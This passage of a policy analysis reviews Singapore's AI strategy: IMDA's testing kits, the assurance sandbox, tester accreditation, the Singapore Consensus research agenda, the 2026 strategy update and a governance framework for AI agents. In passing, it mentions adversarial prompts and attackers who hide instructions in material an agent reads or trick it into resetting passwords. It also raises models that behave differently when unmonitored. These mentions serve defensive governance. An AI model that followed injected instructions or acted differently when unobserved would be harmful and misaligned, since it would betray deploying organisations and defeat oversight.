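Participants asked for common standards and a way to accredit testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. IMDA's first response was the Starter Kit, a voluntary testing guide that it released in draft with the pilot's findings. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get round an application's safeguards. After comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA added bias in decisions to the guide's topics and published the final version in January 2026.

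IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out three steps. A company picks the relevant risks and a pass mark for each, tests the application's output and then its components, and decides whether the results are good enough. There is no universal pass mark because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry bot. That is reasonable, but it lets a careless company set its pass marks too low. Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare, but in January 2026 IMDA was still developing those covering Singapore-specific facts, law and undesirable content.

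The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reported that the sandbox would cover agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy, and would be open to sector regulators. But participants may refuse to have a regulator involved, and taking part brings no regulatory approval. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keeps the pilot's rule on confidential results. The organisers also want to learn something from each new case, for example by covering an untried industry or type of risk. Choosing cases this way is good for learning about testing, but it does not direct the tests to the applications that could do the most harm.

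By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total appears to combine the pilot's 17 applications with 13 added in the Sandbox's first ten months, since the foundation presented 13 new cases that May. The new ones included a legal research tool, an AI recruiter and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. The range is impressive, but the total is a tiny share of the AI applications in use.

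Teo next announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, on 18 May 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) listed it among three safety initiatives that IMDA presented on 14 October. The AI Verify Foundation has since accredited a first batch of firms. It examines their technical competence, finances, capacity and track record, and expects them to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm has tested, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

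The foundation also introduces accredited firms to possible customers, so it both promotes the industry and judges it. An outside standard would make that double role less of a problem. Singapore has proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard's purpose as making results easier to reproduce and compare.

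IMDA's October initiatives also included a second Starter Kit, for testing agents. Only three of the pilot's applications had used a model to direct an agent's steps. An agent's final answer reveals little about how it got there, so the new kit has testers examine the tools the agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026).

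The promise to develop a domestic testing industry has the clearest record of any in Action 13. Within two years of the Paris announcement, Singapore had a published testing method, an accreditation scheme and testing firms with real customers. Evidence that the tested applications became safer is missing, and the confidentiality rule makes it hard to collect.

### What application tests miss

A test of an application shows how a model behaves in one job, with that job's instructions and filters around it. Tests of the model alone cannot replace this. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model can top the public rankings and still fail once it is connected to a company's own data and safeguards.

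A model with dangerous abilities could also pass every test in the Sandbox, because those tests concern other things. SoftServe, for example, had no reason to check whether the model that summarised colonoscopies could help someone write malware, or whether it would behave differently when nothing suggested it was being monitored. The organisers openly described their subject as reliability, as distinct from the safety of models. The participating companies were also volunteers, and companies that invite outsiders to test their products are probably more careful than average, so even published results would not show how the typical application performs.

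The testing programme therefore largely leaves out some of the severe risks that NAIS 2.0 acknowledged, including loss of control. Teo admitted in the keynote that AI safety science "still has quite some way to go" before it can deal with the risks effectively. Singapore's main contribution to that science in 2025 was a research agenda.

### The Singapore Consensus

A month before the summit, more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries had met in Singapore to agree on what the field should study. Teo opened the meeting on 26 April, noting that a general election was seven days away (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). A machine learning conference had drawn about 8,500 participants to Singapore around the same time, which must have made it easier to gather the experts. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety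 Research Priorities.

The Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, including tests for dangerous abilities. Development means building systems that are trustworthy from the start, by specifying what people want, training a system to do it and verifying that it does. Control covers how people can monitor systems already in use and step in when something goes wrong. The division is based on defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. The Assurance Pilot belongs mostly to risk assessment and covers only a small part of it.

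The Consensus was the basis for the agenda of the Ministerial Roundtable on Digital Trust, a closed-door session at the ATxSummit on the afternoon of Teo's keynote. She expected it to shape the ministers' thinking on policy. The researchers' ideas thus reached people who can fund their work or turn it into rules, although the Consensus does not commit any government to do either.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with over 100 people from 12 countries, to identify new priorities in light of recent advances such as agentic AI. Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that AI was changing from something people used occasionally into something that shaped everyday life. The meeting's supporters were the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI; the Frontier Model Forum, an association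 of leading AI developers; and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety.

The Consensus contributes most to Action 15 by bringing those three together, which few governments could easily do. The strategy had asked Singapore to do little more than present its own approach at conferences. Singapore went further by giving researchers from rival countries a place to work out a common agenda, which covers severe risks in more detail than NAIS 2.0 does. Whether the agenda changes what laboratories study will depend on money and on access to the most advanced models, much of which the companies control.

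## The 2026 edition: the strategy itself is revised

Teo announced an update to the strategy in her keynote at the ATxSummit on 20 May 2026, about halfway through the strategy's five years. She called it a "double-click" rather than a system reboot. The vision and the ten enablers remain, though one enabler has a new name. Each enabler now has a single "refreshed priority". The update does not go through the 15 numbered actions of 2023, so readers have to compare the government's account with its promises themselves.

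Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*, gave the reasons for the revision two months later. The government had expected parts of the 2023 text to go out of date almost at once, but it was surprised that individuals were becoming more productive with AI faster than their employers were. People first used personal computers and email at work and later at home, but they often used AI at home first. The update therefore concentrates on getting companies and whole industries to use AI.

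### A council and four Missions

Prime Minister Wong chairs the National AI Council, which the government set up in February 2026 to direct AI policy. Its main project is a set of national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, financial services, healthcare and connectivity (air, sea and land transport). These sectors produce about 40% of Singapore's GDP. The government aims to set problems so specific and difficult that leading AI companies will come to Singapore to work on them.

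Work has begun in aviation. Changi Airport's fifth terminal will let it handle about 50 million more passengers a year, and Teo said that this would require a new air traffic management system as well as a building. The terminal should open by the mid-2030s, according to The Straits Times' *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector*, so the main results will come long after NAIS 2.0 has ended. The update sets no performance target or deadline for any of the Missions. The Missions also bring back some of the 2019 strategy's reliance on flagship projects.

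MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists all ten priorities. Several differ noticeably from the actions of 2023:

| Enabler | Actions of 2023 | Priority of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Attract top creators; reach 15,000 practitioners | Continue both; train "AI bilingual" workers |
| Placemaking, now Ecosystem Integration | Establish an iconic AI site | Connect the AI community at home and abroad |
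| Compute | "Significantly" increase high-performance compute | Use resources efficiently; enable "sufficient" access |
| Data | Build privacy technology; unlock government data for the Public Good | Unlock datasets to transform sectors |
| Trusted Environment | Ensure fit-for-purpose regulation; raise the security baseline | Enable trusted adoption through governance and "societal assurance" |

The stated aim of Trusted Environment has changed from regulation and security to adoption, with governance as a means to it. The government doesn't define societal assurance, but its examples are research on online harms, teaching people to recognise scams and misinformation, and helping workers whose jobs change. These are all useful, but public confidence in AI can rise without the systems becoming any safer, so a survey showing more trust would be poor evidence that this part of the strategy had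 worked.

### What the government reports as done

Some actions have clear results. The Singapore government counts over 70 companies with AI Centres of Excellence (Action 1) and 165 start-ups that have been through accelerator programmes (Action 2). In January 2026 it published the new national research plan that Action 4 required, with more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030. Part of the money will pay for research centres on subjects that include responsible AI, so there will be centres for the safety research promised in 2023, but the government has not published their share of the budget. For Action 9, it opened a co-working space called Lorong AI, added a second site, and plans a larger AI park.

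The update also includes a few measurements of public sector productivity, which Teo's 2025 speech lacked. The planning authority halved the time it takes to draft tender conditions for state land. The transport authority cut the time needed for one type of security report from two weeks to one day. The government selected these successes and gives no average across agencies.

On Action 7, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Most of this rise would probably have happened without the strategy, which was only a year old by the end of that period, because cheap generative AI was spreading in many countries at the time.

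### Fifteen thousand practitioners, and 100,000 bilinguals

The strategy's clearest target is 15,000 AI practitioners. The government reports "good momentum" towards it but gives no headcount. It counted about 4,500 practitioners in 2023, so it could presumably count them again. Steady progress would have meant roughly 9,750 by May 2026.

The partial figures don't show how close Singapore is to its target for AI practitioners. The AI Apprenticeship Programme, which the strategy promised to enlarge, had trained just over 400 practitioners since 2018, according to MDDI (2026). That is less than 4% of the 10,500 extra people the target requires, and some of those trained were already in the 2023 pool. Most of the growth must therefore come from other courses, universities, company placements and recruitment abroad. MOE (2026), the education ministry, reported that 8,000 people had completed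 government-funded career transition courses in information technology between June 2022 and March 2025, and that 44% found new work within six months, but those courses cover much more than AI. In July, Teo called expanding the practitioner pool "a meaningful exercise" but again gave no number.

The government now gives more attention to "AI bilinguals", people who know a field such as accountancy or law and have learned enough about AI to apply it there. It aims to train 100,000 of them over three years, a target Teo first announced in the March budget debate, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore to train 100,000 AI-savvy workers by 2029*. Another 40,000 technology professionals are to learn skills such as managing systems of AI agents.

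The shift makes sense because a process engineer, unlike most data scientists, knows which faults stop a production line. But the new target is easier to meet than the old one, because the standard is lower and the government was still defining that standard after announcing the number. BritCham Singapore's *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme* quotes Teo asking what "minimum vocabulary" of AI an accountant needs. Until each profession has an answer, the 100,000 bilinguals will just be people who have attended a course.

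For the top researchers of Action 5, which had no quota, the update mentions nine visiting professors.

### More computing power, within limits

The strongest evidence on Action 10 is the national supercomputing centre's ASPIRE 2A+, which has 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These are the small public share of GPUs that the 2023 strategy promised. Researchers have used the centre's machines to train MERaLiON, model the climate and develop a hospital tool that codes medical documents. The government's figure for ASPIRE 2A+'s peak speed, 21.7 petaflops, understates what the machine can do for AI. It works out to about 68 trillion calculations a second per chip, which matches the H100's rating for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. AI training uses lower precision, at which the same chips are roughly 15 times as fast.

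A successor, ASPIRE 2B, is due to enter service from 2026. The government also plans to connect its own machines to cloud services and partner centres abroad. This is a sensible response to a shortage of land and power, but it makes part of the computing supply depend on other countries. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028 and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029, though neither sum can be converted into a number of chips.

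The results of the Enterprise Compute Initiative are still unknown. When He Ting Ru asked how much support employers had received for building AI capability, the manpower ministry replied that it was "too early to provide meaningful disbursement figures" for new schemes such as this one (MOM's *Written Answer to PQ on AI Capability Building Support* (2026)).

Data centre capacity has hardly grown. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) put it at more than 1.6 GW in October 2026, but that total includes the 200 MW the government had allocated in August. Without it, the figure is about the same as in 2024. The change from "significantly" more compute to "sufficient" access fits these limits. It also makes the commitment harder to test, since the government hasn't said how much would be sufficient.

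The government promised a Digital Infrastructure Act in the update. It introduced the bill on 8 September, as AsiaOne's *Security and sustainability of data centres and cloud service to strengthen* (2026) reported, and parliament passed it on 7 October with the support of all MPs. Data centres that need at least 3 MW for their computing equipment must hold a licence and meet an energy-efficiency standard. Those that need 10 MW, and cloud providers with average yearly revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore, must also plan for disasters and report serious disruptions and cyber incidents. IMDA can fine a company S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore.

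IMDA has yet to set the efficiency standard, so the law's electricity savings are still unknown. Dennis Tan, an MP, welcomed the law as Singapore's first on how data centres use electricity and water, but questioned its exemptions for government agencies (CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026)).

### The data concierge and the missing pilots

The update does not mention the data concierge. In 2023 the government promised only to assess whether such an office was feasible, though the Montreal AI Ethics Institute told its readers that the government would create one. The government may have assessed the idea and rejected it, or given the work to an office with another name. It does promise to "facilitate access" to data for the Missions, and a separate system will give researchers access to public sector data. Amendments to the Public Sector (Governance) Act, which take effect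 in the second half of 2026, will remove one obstacle a concierge would have faced by clarifying when agencies may share data with outsiders for public policy purposes.

Progress on Action 11 is easier to see. The government has published a guide to synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records without copying them. Its sandbox for privacy technologies has supported nine projects in finance, healthcare and advertising.

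The update also omits three of the more specific promises under Action 13: the watermarking pilots, the model card pilots and the common platform for regulators. The 2024 framework recommended watermarks and a "food label" for models, but that is not the same as testing them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for AI risk in finance, and the health authorities revised their own AI guidelines. These regulators may coordinate on a platform that the government saw no need to publicise. Updates like this highlight successes, so an omission is weak evidence that officials dropped a promise, but it leaves the public without any evidence that they kept it.

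Action 14 has a better record. The government issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024 and later consulted on an addendum about AI agents. It has also built a tool that tests public sector AI systems before release and another that blocks unsafe behaviour while they run.

### A framework for agents

The main governance document of the 2026 summit was a new version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Teo launched the first version at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, and according to the Singapore government it was the first such guidance from any government. IMDA then revised the framework after comments from more than 60 companies and added case studies. Like its predecessors, it is voluntary, and it is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

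IMDA describes an agent by its action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A programming agent that can list files but must ask before opening one has little of either, while one that browses the web, writes code and releases it unaided has a lot of both. Harm is worse when an agent can reach sensitive data or take irreversible steps. It is more likely when the task is complex or when the agent reads outside material, where an attacker can hide instructions.

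The advice has four parts. An organisation should first decide whether the task suits an agent, then limit what the agent can reach. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system to written instructions, because a model may fail to follow a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, for example, the system should block access to it. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should not have more permissions than the person it acts for.

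The second part makes people accountable and requires their approval before actions such as making payments or deleting data. IMDA recognises that this safeguard can become less effective over time, because people who supervise a reliable system start to approve everything. Organisations should therefore track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, to identify those who approve requests without checking them. The third part covers technical controls, with tests before release, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. The last part is about users, who need to know what the agent can do and should keep enough skill to work without it.

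One case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that its developers released with few security controls. IMDA advises against running it unmodified in critical systems, installing it on devices with sensitive data, or giving a single agent unrestricted access.

Another example shows how much depends on an organisation's own judgement. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The method is good, but the classification looks too generous. Dayos regards everything in this tier as fully reversible, including password resets and access requests. If an attacker tricks the agent into resetting a password, the company can change it back but can't recover the data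 the attacker has copied.

IMDA lets the deployer make the final decision about whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That works when the deployer would bear the loss, but less well when customers or the public would. In July, Teo said that the errors agents make are "honestly not completely well understood".

At the same summit, Google contributed a whitepaper on tests it had run with three Singaporean agencies since August 2025. The tests involved AI agents that operate a computer as a person would.

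### Partnerships in the name of the public good

IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) presented new agreements with OpenAI and Google under the heading "Accelerating AI for Public Good". OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to applied AI, training, and wider access for citizens, companies and the public sector. Google's National AI Partnership covers social problems, workforce skills and security. The announcement gives no measurable results for either agreement, and IMDA did not break down OpenAI's sum.

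In *Moving fast with AI*, Siew (2026) asked Teo how the government chooses such partners. Teo said that a collaboration must fit Singapore's needs, which at this stage meant wider adoption, scientific research and a deeper understanding of AI risks. These criteria are reasonable, but a company that teaches a population to use its products also gains customers, so such agreements would be commercially attractive even without any appeal to the public good.

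The phrase "public good" was already broad in 2023, when the government used it for the strategy's whole vision. But the government also used it more narrowly, as a test for who should receive public data and scarce chips. The title of the 2026 data priority replaces that test with the transformation of industries. As a result, the phrase now covers more commercial activity and is less useful for deciding who gets public resources. Some of the older meaning survives in practice, for example in the plan to extend Singapore's open language datasets to neglected languages elsewhere in the global South.

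### The argument over binding law

One argument for binding rules is that companies can ignore guidance. A careless company can skip the tests, release its product before its competitors and leave others to bear the harm. A legal duty would apply to that company too, and would give an injured customer a standard to cite in court.

The government replies that it learns from voluntary frameworks before it legislates. In the update, it says it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", but finds it useful to test its assumptions first. This argument is fair when applied to agents, which are changing so fast that detailed rules written in January 2026 would have needed revision by May. It is less convincing for incident reporting, which doesn't depend on how an agent works and would show the government which of its assumptions were wrong.

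Singapore does legislate against specific harms. A 2024 law bans realistic deepfakes of candidates during election periods. In July 2026 Edwin Tong, the law minister, said that the country no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, citing fake news and cybercrime as examples (CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026)). Tong's position is in tension with Wong's argument that AI's future is too unpredictable for strict rules.

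Data centres are a closer comparison. Singapore's new law replaces voluntary standards with mandatory ones to prevent failures like the 2023 outage that disrupted banking and payments (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*). Starting with guidance and legislating after an accident is tolerable when the damage is a day of disrupted banking, but it is a poor plan for the most severe AI risks, where the first accident could be catastrophic.

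The update goes a little further than the 2023 promise to "consider updates" to laws. The government is now "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation" (a law that applies across sectors), though the update sets no date. Ministers' language became firmer in the autumn. On 17 September, as several heads of AI companies called for slower model development, Teo wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*; AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026)). In October she said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026)). Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government was strengthening its frameworks for agents (CNA's *Singapore government running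 trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026)).

If Teo meant the comparison with aviation seriously, it implies much more than guidance. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, license pilots and require airlines to report accidents. They don't require manufacturers to prove that their aircraft will never crash, the impossible standard Wong attached to licensing in 2023. Regulating AI this way would be a large change in policy for Singapore.

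On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told parliament that the government was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)). She was replying to a motion by the MP Tin Pei Ling on a national digital identity infrastructure. Identity is one area where voluntary guidance is not enough. A company can follow IMDA's advice and give each of its agents a verifiable identity, but a bank or shop that deals with those agents can check it only if both accept the same system.
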